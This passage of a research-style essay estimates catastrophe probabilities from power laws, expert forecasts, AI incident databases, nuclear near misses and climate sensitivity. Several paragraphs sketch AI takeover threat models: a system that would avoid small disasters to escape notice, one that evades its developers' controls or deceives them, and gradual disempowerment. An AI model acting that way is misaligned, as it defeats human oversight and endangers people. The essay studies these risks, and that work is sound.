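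Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with known death tolls for 182. Their α of 0.71 is for the share of the world's population killed per year, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures. One curve fitted the whole period, although the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur once in 91 years at the rate of outbreaks at the time, but once in 400 years at the rate from 2000 to 2019. They left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, so their curve describes disease without modern medicine.

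### From 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The experts gave a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by the same date.

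The following calculation is an illustration and not part of the survey. It finds the α that would put both of the experts' forecasts on one power law in deaths. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, or 16.4 million times 50. If events happen at random, a 62 percent chance of at least one means that −ln(1 − 0.62) = 0.97 events are expected, and a 2 percent chance means 0.02. The larger event is then 48 times rarer, so

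α = ln(48) / ln(16,400,000) = 0.23.

Keeping the 62 percent and changing α gives very different chances of a catastrophe:

| α | Basis | Chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | Fits both LEAP forecasts | 2% |
| 0.34 | Corral's power law for epidemics | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | Close to Clauset's value for wars | 0.02% |
| 0.62 | Cirillo and Taleb's value for epidemics | 0.003% |

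If AI accidents have a tail like that of wars, they account for only about 1 percent of the catastrophe risk the experts forecast. The experts therefore do not seem to think of a catastrophe as a larger version of an ordinary accident. Part of the gap could come from the survey, because people struggle to express very small probabilities, and the institute's experiment on the public showed how much the format of a question can change their answers.

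The two questions also measure different things. The catastrophe question requires deaths, which can accumulate over five years, while financial damage alone can satisfy the question about the smaller event. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to be an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, either of which could be very expensive without killing many people. If half of the 62 percent is for events that would meet only the financial test, the chance of an event with 50 deaths is 31 percent, and α falls to 0.18. Correcting for this mismatch would make the experts' forecasts look even less like a single power law.

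Other forecasts mix deaths and money too. The Forecasting Research Institute says AIRO's severity thresholds can be reached through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which could also mean deaths or damage. *probability of ai caused disaster*, a post on LessWrong, describes a prediction market that converts deaths into dollars.

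| Forecast | Deaths | Or damage | Damage treated as equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, smaller disaster | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Prediction market | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| AIRO, one of its thresholds | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| MIT | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The implied value of a death differs by a factor of 20,000 across these forecasts, so anyone plotting them on one curve must first separate deaths from damage. An event that causes $100 billion in damage and no deaths would count as a catastrophe in the MIT survey but would not reach AIRO's threshold of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion.

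### Whether a catastrophe would be a larger accident

*The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* points out that a single power law for wars implies that catastrophic wars are not fundamentally different from small ones. This is plausible if large wars are small wars that kept growing.

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested that idea with yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. In any given year, the fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly, in both civil wars and wars between states. But very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, while wars between states did not. This helps explain why the average civil war since 1946 has killed about 21,000 soldiers and fighters, and the average war between states about 93,000. The sample has only 22 wars between states, but it shows how extrapolation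 can fail, since someone who studied only small civil wars could easily overestimate how bad the largest would be.

Power failures and cyberattacks might grow in a similar way, by spreading through connected systems until someone stops them. A takeover by AI would probably work differently, because a system that planned to seize control would have a reason to avoid small disasters that would alert people. The absence of small takeovers is therefore weak evidence against a large one. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses another possibility, in which abrupt jumps in an AI system produce a heavy tail of outcomes. Records from before such a jump might reveal little about what comes after it.

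The extrapolation covers only the risk from ordinary accidents, so the experts are right not to rely on accidents alone. But this does not justify the specific figure of 2 percent. The risk of a takeover has to be estimated separately, and it could be far higher or lower.

Small disasters could also make large ones less likely by prompting governments and companies to introduce safeguards, as some of LEAP's forecasters expected. The experts gave even odds that the smaller disaster, if it happens, would come by 2035, which would leave 15 years to act before 2050. Governments may act sooner, as the experts also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

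Safeguards tend to address the kind of accident that prompted them. For example, a rule requiring manual backups for power grids would do little to stop an AI system that deceives its developers.

### What AI incident records leave out

An exponent estimated from AI failures would be better than one borrowed from wars, but estimating it would require reliable data on the size of those failures. The main public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD, collect news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of reported incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use AI, and how often using it causes harm.

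Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. Using figures from OpenAI, the researchers estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of two thirds. The number of people seeking this kind of support from chatbots grew even faster, so the share of conversations that went wrong fell from about 60 to 33 percent. These estimates assume that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, but no plausible correction would bring them close to the database's counts.

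Failing to record small incidents can make the tail look too heavy. Suppose 1,000 AI accidents each kill at least one person, and ten of them kill at least 100. Raising the threshold 100-fold makes accidents 100 times rarer, so α is 1. If journalists report all ten large accidents but only a tenth of the others, the database will contain 109 accidents, and α will appear to be 0.52. Extrapolating from 100 deaths to a million would overestimate the risk of an accident that kills at least a million people by a factor of more than 80.

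Other gaps hide serious harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that databases favour sudden and alarming events over harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), databases also overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. Reporting also changes over time. Public interest in AI can increase reports, while familiarity can make individual failures less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that growing underreporting is probably the much larger effect in the AI Incident Database.

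Near misses could make up for some of the missing data, as they do for asteroids. Aviation has a mature system for reporting them confidentially, but *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) finds that reporting is less standardised for AI in healthcare and content moderation. An AI system that evades its developers' controls but is caught before it kills anyone adds nothing to a record of deaths, yet it may be better evidence about the risk of a takeover than a fatal car crash is. If nobody catches the system, the incident may never be reported.

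New laws will fill only part of this gap. California requires a few leading AI developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and losses of control, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the state does not require those reports to be made public. The European Union's reporting rules are broader, but they do not require the reports to be combined or published.

### Imagining disasters and then pricing them

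Even a complete record contains only what has already happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn of the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's name for mistaking the worst past event for the worst possible one. A power law avoids the simplest form of this mistake. With Clauset's exponent, a war at least ten times as deadly as the Second World War is only about 3.4 times rarer than one at least as deadly. But a curve fitted to past events cannot account for a new kind of disaster.

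Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should imagine disasters in detail and another should price them as insurers do. They take the idea from a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. One of its scenarios is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specifies the street corner and the direction of the wind. For AI, the process would have four steps:

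1. An agency writes a detailed account of a possible AI disaster.
2. Underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. They also update their estimates for known kinds of disaster as new events occur.
4. The agency combines and publishes the results, then writes another scenario.

A scenario with a 1 percent chance each year and a loss of $500 billion adds $5 billion to the expected annual loss. An analyst who works only from past events but has a 20 percent chance of thinking of this scenario anyway would leave out $4 billion of that on average. In general, the average omission is (1 − π)λξ, where π is the chance of thinking of the scenario, λ is its annual rate and ξ is its average loss.

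This formula assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right. If they greatly overestimate the danger, the analyst who ignores the scenario may be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses have no "reality check", but they assume that the underwriters' errors cancel out on average, which is doubtful if they all read the same vivid story. The scenarios must not overlap, or the total will count some losses twice. The average loss must also be finite, which rules out a power law with α of 1 or less unless it has a cap like the one Cirillo and Taleb used.

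The proposal is still useful because it produces specific claims that other people can challenge. Carpenter and colleagues think it could also restrain exaggerated fears, since a detailed scenario shows what would have to happen. They want the writers and the underwriters to remain independent of each other. The total would still omit disasters that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that imagining many disasters may make people overconfident that they have missed little.

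### From catastrophe to permanent loss

A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than 7 billion people alive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat whether a disaster leads to permanent loss as a separate question. In their main chain of events, an AI failure or misuse has serious effects, these spread widely, and attempts to stop them fail, resulting in a catastrophe for civilisation. The catastrophe becomes existential only if people cannot preserve or rebuild what they need for a worthwhile future. They argue that every step needs its own evidence, and they give no probabilities.

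A power law is of little help in estimating how likely a disaster that kills much of humanity is to kill everyone. With an α of 0.5, about 32 percent of disasters that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone, because extinction is only ten times larger. Cirillo and Taleb's capped curve puts the chance at zero, because its death tolls approach the world's population but never reach it. Both results follow from the choice of curve, and neither uses evidence about whether survivors could recover. People live far apart and in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would survive.

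If one in ten catastrophes of the kind LEAP asked about led to permanent loss, the experts' 2 percent would imply a 0.2 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2050 through this route. If one in 100 did, the chance would be 0.02 percent.

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a route to permanent loss of control that need not involve any disaster or deaths. People could gradually hand important decisions to AI systems until they had no realistic way of taking them back. This risk would add to the figures above. Handing over decisions is not enough to cause a permanent loss of control, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the systems. Evidence about this risk would have to come from checking whether they still can, which incident databases do not record.

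## Nuclear war and climate change: sudden and slow risks compared

An AI catastrophe could come in a single day or build up over decades, and people would need different evidence to predict each kind. Nuclear war and climate change are useful comparisons because researchers have studied both for much longer than AI risk. A nuclear war could kill millions of people within an hour of the first launch, while the climate will go on responding to today's emissions for centuries.

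### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. This record is about as long as that of the hypothetical 80-year-old technology used earlier to illustrate the rule of succession, and it too is compatible with an average annual risk anywhere from zero to a little under 4 percent.

That average may hide large swings in risk. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that the chance of nuclear war rises and falls with political tension. Suppose the Cuban Missile Crisis gave 1962 a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the lower end of President Kennedy's estimate, and every other year had a 0.1 percent chance. The world would still have had a 62 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 81 years. A long peace can therefore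 include a few extremely dangerous weeks, and it is poor evidence about whether this year is dangerous.

Counting the Second World War as a nuclear war instead gives a rate of one in 72 years at the time Baum and colleagues wrote. They reject that estimate, mainly because the circumstances cannot recur. No country had nuclear weapons when the war began, and only one had them when it ended, so that country had no retaliation to fear. They also think the anthropic shadow makes the record understate the danger somewhat, but most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them, so any correction for this would be small.

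### Counting near misses

Near misses are far more common than nuclear wars. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, a review for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, list 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when they believe someone nearly used nuclear weapons. Five were conflicts that escalated, such as the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil. In another five, people or machines mistook something harmless for an attack:

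- In 1979, operators at the US air defence command took a training tape for a real Soviet attack.
- In 1980, a faulty computer chip set off an alert at the same command.
- In September 1983, a Soviet warning centre reported American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not pass it on as an attack.
- In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer, which simulated a nuclear attack, alarmed the Soviet Union.
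- In 1995, Russian forces mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile.

The other three were a miscommunication, a false warning from a spy, and the failed Soviet coup of 1991, when it was unclear who controlled the weapons.

Lewis and colleagues were interested in misjudgement, so they left out the 1961 Berlin crisis, in which they think both sides escalated deliberately. They also left out accidents with the weapons themselves, such as the one at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, when a bomber broke up in flight. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* quotes a declassified report, according to which only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" prevented a major catastrophe.

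Wider definitions give longer lists. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, including the Second World War. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, 49 in total. A count of 13, 49 or 60 therefore does not measure danger without an estimate of how close each incident came to war.

### From incidents to probabilities

Baum and colleagues provide a structure for that estimate. They divide the routes to nuclear war into 14 scenarios on two main branches. On one branch, a state knows it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first because of some other threat. On the other, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun and launches what it thinks is a retaliation. The total rate of nuclear war is

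λ(war) = λ(threat) × P(strike | threat) + λ(false belief) × P(launch | false belief),

where each λ is a number of events per year and each P is the chance that one such event ends in war.

The first branch has six scenarios, because a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis can each escalate intentionally or by mistake. The second has four kinds of false alarm and four kinds of nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as a terrorist bomb. Researchers can use historical incidents to help estimate how often each scenario begins. Baum and colleagues did not assign probabilities, because historians disagree too much about how close the incidents came to nuclear war.

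They illustrate the difficulty with a 2008 model by Martin Hellman of a crisis like the one over Cuba. Hellman counted three events in about 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three did. He had no cases from which to estimate the next two steps, the first use of a nuclear weapon and the escalation to full-scale war, so he gave each a range of 10 to 50 percent. The product is

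0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year.

The whole 25-fold range comes from the two steps without data. The true uncertainty is larger because three events are a very small sample.

There are more data on false alarms. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) traces an alarm through the American chain of command. When one kind of sensor gives a signal, operators hold a conference to check it. They held between 43 and 255 of these conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second kind of sensor gives a matching signal, they hold a more serious conference, which happened six times in those seven years. If they remain confident in the warning, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch.

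Barrett and colleagues had effectively no cases of false alarms getting through the last two steps, so they started from Laplace's prior and updated on the alarms that had gone no further. Their median estimate for a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia was 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. The median falls to 0.3 percent if leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times. The top of the range is hard to believe, because at 7 percent a year the two countries would have had only about a 6 percent chance of getting from 1975, when the modelled systems came into use, to 2013 without such a launch.

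A longer list of near misses does surprisingly little to narrow the range. Suppose there have been n near misses in T years and none led to war. The rule of three puts the chance that any one of them leads to war at no more than 3/n, and they happen n/T times a year, so the upper limit on the annual risk is

(n/T) × (3/n) = 3/T.

The number of near misses does not change the upper limit on the annual probability of nuclear war, because each extra incident is both another opportunity for war and another occasion when people avoided it. Baum and colleagues' 59 incidents other than the Second World War give the same limit as 72 years of peace with no incidents, about 4 percent a year. Similarly, in the model of Barrett and colleagues, fewer false alarms mean fewer successes to learn from. This raises the estimated chance that a given alarm reaches the president, which partly offsets the benefit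 of having fewer alarms.

Forecasters give lower figures. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked about a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* reports medians of 5 percent from experts and 1 percent from superforecasters for an event of that size. Over 21 years, these amount to about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year. The median estimate from Barrett and colleagues would imply a 17 percent chance of a mistaken launch over the same period, counting only two countries and one type of cause. A launch could kill fewer than 10 million people, but that probably does not explain the whole difference, and the superforecasters must think false alarms are much less dangerous than the model implies.

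Comparing how policies change the risk is easier than estimating the total risk. Barrett and colleagues found that the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have longer to check an alarm. The ratio between those figures could be roughly right even if both are wrong. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes, for similar reasons, that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones.

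### Luck or working safeguards

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that on several occasions one person's decision to disobey procedure prevented a disaster. Tertrais looked at much of the same history and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were careful and the incidents did not come very close to war. Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. Nine of the 13 incidents on the Chatham House list came after 1962.

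The absence of war rules out only the most extreme version of the argument from luck. The table treats the 13 incidents as independent and equally dangerous:

| Chance that each incident leads to nuclear use | Chance that none of the 13 does |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 1% | 88% |

The incidents almost certainly did not each have a 50 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. But the record favours a 1 percent chance per incident over a 10 percent chance by only about 3.5 to 1, so someone who began with a strong opinion either way could reasonably keep it. The incidents were also not independent, since four of them took place within two months in 1962.

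The historical details are also in dispute. During the Cuban crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Baum and colleagues describe two accounts of what followed. In one, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In the other, Arkhipov helped to calm the captain, who never came close to firing. Depending on which account is right, the incident was either one of the nearest misses in history or hardly a near miss at all.

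What stopped each incident also matters. In 1980, a workman at a missile silo in Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool that punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded and threw out its nine-megaton warhead, which did not detonate. Arms Control Wonk (2019) examines whether luck can explain why none of the many serious accidents with nuclear weapons has caused a nuclear explosion. Luck probably cannot explain all of them. Engineers can test a warhead's safety features thousands of times, but nobody can test how many officers in Petrov's position would have made the same decision. Human judgement is an effective, if unwritten, safeguard if nearly all of them would have, but the world was lucky in 1983 if only half would have.

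Underestimating the risk of nuclear war would do more harm than overestimating it. *Too Close for Comfort* recommends giving leaders more time to decide and avoiding large exercises when tensions are high. Both measures would be sensible even if Tertrais is right. *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, since confident leaders may take more risks in a crisis.

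### Incidents still secret

Governments classify most information about nuclear alarms, partly for security and perhaps partly to avoid embarrassment. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) acknowledges that there are few public data on how often alarms have occurred, even in the United States. The model assumes that Soviet and Russian warning systems work much like American ones.

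Countries that are more open about their nuclear incidents therefore look more dangerous. Lewis and colleagues found no reported case of near use of nuclear weapons in China, and almost nothing is known about North Korea, but they warn against taking either as a sign of safety. They say their 13 cases could be a complete list or a small fraction of the total.

More incidents would not necessarily mean more risk, because the number of incidents cancels out when calculating the upper limit on the risk. Secret incidents matter if they came closer to war than the known ones. Officials have the most reason to hide the worst failures, which would make the public record too reassuring. But witnesses and journalists are also most motivated to reveal dramatic incidents, so nobody can be sure whether the record understates or overstates the danger.

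### Warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide

For climate change, scientists can measure the cause directly and estimate much of the effect from physics. The key quantity is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the amount by which the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. They estimate it from three main kinds of evidence:

- **Physical processes.** Satellites and detailed models indicate how clouds, water vapour and ice strengthen or weaken the warming.
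- **Warming since the nineteenth century.** Scientists compare it with the greenhouse gases people have added. Air pollution has hidden some of the warming by reflecting sunlight, and the oceans are still catching up, so a high sensitivity is hard to exclude this way.
- **Ancient climates.** Ice ages and earlier warm periods show how the Earth responded to large changes, but both the temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels are often uncertain.

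Scientists combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. In a simplified example, climate sensitivity is 2, 3 or 6°C, and all three values are equally plausible at first. Each kind of evidence is 30 percent as likely if the sensitivity is 2 or 6°C as it is if the sensitivity is 3°C.

| Sensitivity | Probability from one kind of evidence | Probability from three independent kinds |
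|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 19% | 2.6% |
| 3°C | 62% | 95% |
| 6°C | 19% | 2.6% |

Three weak arguments against 6°C combine into a strong one only if their errors are independent. If one mistake about clouds affected all three, the true probability could be much closer to 19 percent.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity in its 2021 assessment. It gave at least a 66 percent probability that sensitivity is between 2.5 and 4°C, and at least a 90 percent probability that it is between 2 and 5°C. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) attribute to the same assessment an 18 percent chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. That is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's ranges, because nearly half of the 18 percent would have to fall between 4.5 and 5°C.

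High values remain difficult to exclude because of how feedbacks work. Doubled carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2°C of warming on its own. If feedbacks return a fraction f of any warming as further warming, the total is

1.2 + 1.2f + 1.2f² + … = 1.2/(1 − f).

With f at 0.6, the total is 3°C. Lowering f to 0.4 reduces the total to 2°C, while raising f to 0.8 increases it to 6°C. Symmetric uncertainty in f therefore produces a long tail of high temperatures. Future emissions add to the uncertainty. If carbon dioxide reached 2.5 times its pre-industrial level, the eventual warming would be about 4°C at a sensitivity of 3°C and 6.6°C at a sensitivity of 5°C.

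### From warming to collapse

Estimating how many people would die at a given temperature is much harder. Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the question. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9 percent discussed extreme health effects or wider risks such as famine and conflict in any depth.

Evidence suggests that climate change could cause severe harm. In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the annual chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C. By about 2070, some 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million now. But whether the heat kills people or poor harvests lead to famine depends on food stocks, trade, migration, wealth and how governments behave, all of which could change a great deal in 50 years.

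Kemp and colleagues expect the worst outcomes to come from combinations of problems. If a drought causes a food shortage, governments might ban food exports, which could cause unrest and war elsewhere. Warming could also make it harder to recover from an unrelated disaster. Climate change and nuclear war may therefore not be independent risks, and an analyst who studies them separately could miss a war that warming helped to cause, or count it twice.

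They give no probability of collapse and say that nobody can objectively assign one, because researchers do not know the full range of outcomes or the chain of causes. They also count an event as a global catastrophe only if it involves the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of systems such as the food supply, whereas most forecasters here set the threshold at the loss of a tenth of the population. No existing climate model could confirm or refute Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from climate change.

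Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie think *Climate Endgame* exaggerates the neglect. In their reply, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), they objected that climate research already relies heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. The 2 billion figure, for instance, assumes fairly high emissions and population growth. Both sides can be partly right, because researchers could overuse extreme emissions scenarios and still rarely study how societies break down. But the criticism weakens any argument that treats a high-emissions scenario as the expected future.

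### What ancient warmings can show

According to Kemp and colleagues, the IPCC's worst scenarios would bring back, by the twenty-second century, temperatures last seen about 50 million years ago. Past warm periods show that extreme warmth is physically possible, that ice sheets can disappear, and that warming can continue long after the carbon enters the air. Kemp and colleagues also note that climate change played a part in all five standard mass extinctions.

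About 56 million years ago, the planet warmed by roughly 5°C over several thousand years, while people could cause similar warming in a few centuries. Slower warming gives species more time to move or adapt and the oceans more time to absorb carbon, so the effects of that episode may understate what would happen now. But fossil and rock records blur short events, a problem that also affects estimates of extinction rates. If the ancient carbon was released in a few rapid bursts, the difference in speed is smaller than it appears.

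Ancient warmings provide no evidence about farming, trade or governments, which did not exist then. Kemp and colleagues turn instead to past societies that collapsed or changed after regional shifts in climate. This evidence is also weak, because a modern country can import food after a failed harvest, which protects it from a local drought but may expose it to a failure elsewhere in the trading system.

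### Five differences between sudden and slow risks

The comparison with AI is on the right.

| | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can measure beforehand | Warheads, alert levels, some false alarms | Emissions, temperatures, ice, harvests | Performance on tests, some misbehaviour |
| Whether partial events come first | Crises and false alarms, but no small nuclear war | Heatwaves, floods and crop failures | Accidents and misuse, but perhaps no small takeovers |
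| Time to respond | Half an hour at most after a warning | Decades | Unknown, and less if progress is rapid |
| How responses change the risk | High alert deters attack but makes mistakes likelier | Lower emissions reduce it | Safeguards reduce it, while racing to compete increases it |
| What delays hide | Worn-out safeguards, and famine after a war | Damage already under way | Undetected flaws and growing dependence |

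The quantities people measure for climate change are the ones that cause the harm, but nobody can measure the most important quantity for nuclear war, which is how willing leaders are to launch. The number of warheads worldwide fell by two thirds after 1986, but Lewis and colleagues thought the risk might be rising again as more countries in tense regions acquired them. AI is closer to nuclear war in this respect, because developers can test what a system is able to do much more reliably than what it would do with a real chance to gain power.

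Partial events help to estimate the probability of a larger event only if the larger event develops from them. Heatwaves help scientists to estimate the effects of worse heatwaves, at least until warming crosses some threshold. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats a conventional war turning nuclear separately from a limited nuclear war becoming an all-out one. Many conventional wars have stopped short of nuclear use, but no one has had a chance to observe whether a limited nuclear war would become an all-out one. Ordinary AI accidents are similarly poor evidence about an AI takeover.

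Whether there is enough time to respond to a risk depends on how quickly people can act. Barrett and colleagues estimate that leaders would have up to half an hour to decide whether to launch if a missile came from another continent, and almost no time if it came from a nearby submarine. Governments have had decades to deal with climate change, but emissions were still rising after 30 years of negotiations. The forecasters who consider rapid AI progress more dangerous were also comparing the time available with how quickly people can act.

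People's responses to a risk also change its probability. Kemp and colleagues cite a range of 2.1 to 3.9°C of warming by 2100 on the trajectory at the time, and a central estimate of 2.1°C if governments met all their long-term pledges. A forecast of 3.9°C could turn out wrong because governments acted on it, as may have happened with some warnings about nuclear proliferation. Some responses are themselves risky. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if the spraying suddenly stopped, the warming it had masked would return quickly. Spraying could therefore improve the most likely outcome while making the worst one worse. Nuclear alerts involve a similar trade-off, and Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis both countries would accept weaker evidence of an attack.

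### Extinction debt and other delays

The clearest example of a hidden delay is extinction debt, meaning species that survive for now but are already committed to die out unless conditions improve. Ecologists often estimate its size from the relationship between area and number of species, S = cA^z, where z is typically around 0.25. Suppose a forest with 1,000 species found nowhere else shrinks to a tenth of its area. The number it can support in the long run falls to

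1,000 × 0.1^0.25 = 562,

so 438 species will eventually disappear. If half of the doomed species die out every 50 years, a survey after 25 years will find only 128 extinctions, and the other 310 are the debt. A biologist who counted only completed extinctions would report less than a third of the loss.

The calculation probably exaggerates the debt in many real forests. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in 2011 that using the species–area curve in reverse overestimates extinctions, because the area that must be lost to eliminate a species is generally larger than the area that must be surveyed to find its first individual. The debt can also change, since people can restore habitat or move animals before the species die out. Adding an assumed debt to the Red List's count is therefore unreliable.

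Kemp and colleagues describe modelling in which about 2°C of warming commits the West Antarctic ice sheet to irreversible loss, and returning temperatures to present levels does not restore it. Sea levels would keep rising long after the decision that caused the rise.

A sudden disaster can have slow causes and effects. In 2013, the US Air Force punished two missile officers who had left a blast door open while a crew member slept, and other officers said this happened more often than anyone reported. A safeguard can weaken like this for years without an accident. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and put up to 2 billion people at risk of starvation, so most of the deaths might come long after the attacks. The more extreme predictions of nuclear winter remain controversial.

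### Slow catastrophes caused by AI

Natural dangers can be sudden, like an asteroid impact, or slow, like an ice age, and so can human-made ones, like nuclear war and today's climate change. Sudden events also differ in how much warning they give. Astronomers can sometimes predict an asteroid's path decades ahead, while a false alarm can lead to a decision about nuclear war within minutes.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow alternative to the sudden takeover that discussions of AI often focus on. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems could do most of this work better and more cheaply, the people in charge would have less reason to consider everyone else. In time, they too might have to hand their decisions to AI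 to stay competitive.

People could lose influence without any AI system plotting against them. Each company or ministry could have a good reason to adopt AI, because refusing would mean falling behind a rival. The changes could also reinforce one another. As people lost economic importance, they would have less influence over the laws that might protect them, and AI-made news and entertainment could make the change seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and perhaps in extinction.

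The main objection is that people need not be economically useful to keep power. Pensioners vote and own property although they no longer work, and voters could tax AI companies or forbid machines to hold certain offices. Faithful AI advisers might even strengthen ordinary people's position. Kulveit and colleagues must assume these protections would weaken under pressure, which is plausible but has no close historical precedent. They give no probability for the outcome.

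On the five points above, gradual disempowerment is more like climate change than nuclear war. People could measure some of it in advance, for example through the share of income that goes to workers or the share of official decisions that nobody reviews. Partial losses would come first, and there might be decades to respond. But nothing like climate sensitivity connects those measurements to a final outcome, and a country might not discover that it could no longer reverse a decision until it tried.

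### Mistakes that each speed invites

With sudden risks, people easily mistake a quiet period for a low hazard. They can also make the opposite mistake, treating a vivid crisis as typical and applying its danger to every year. If every year carried the one-in-three risk that Kennedy saw in 1962, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for ten years would be under 2 percent.

People tend to judge slow risks by extending the present trend. This can underestimate the danger if damage is delayed or warming crosses a threshold, or overestimate it if people adapt and change course. People may also assume that a slow problem always leaves time to fix it. In the forest example, a government that waited until 128 species had died out would still have 310 doomed species to save, and many of them might have too few members left to recover.

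Forecasters can make both sets of mistakes about AI, because nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe would be sudden or gradual. Another year without a takeover is some evidence against a high annual chance of a sudden takeover, but it is much weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, since people could give up a little more control every year without any event that a forecaster would count.
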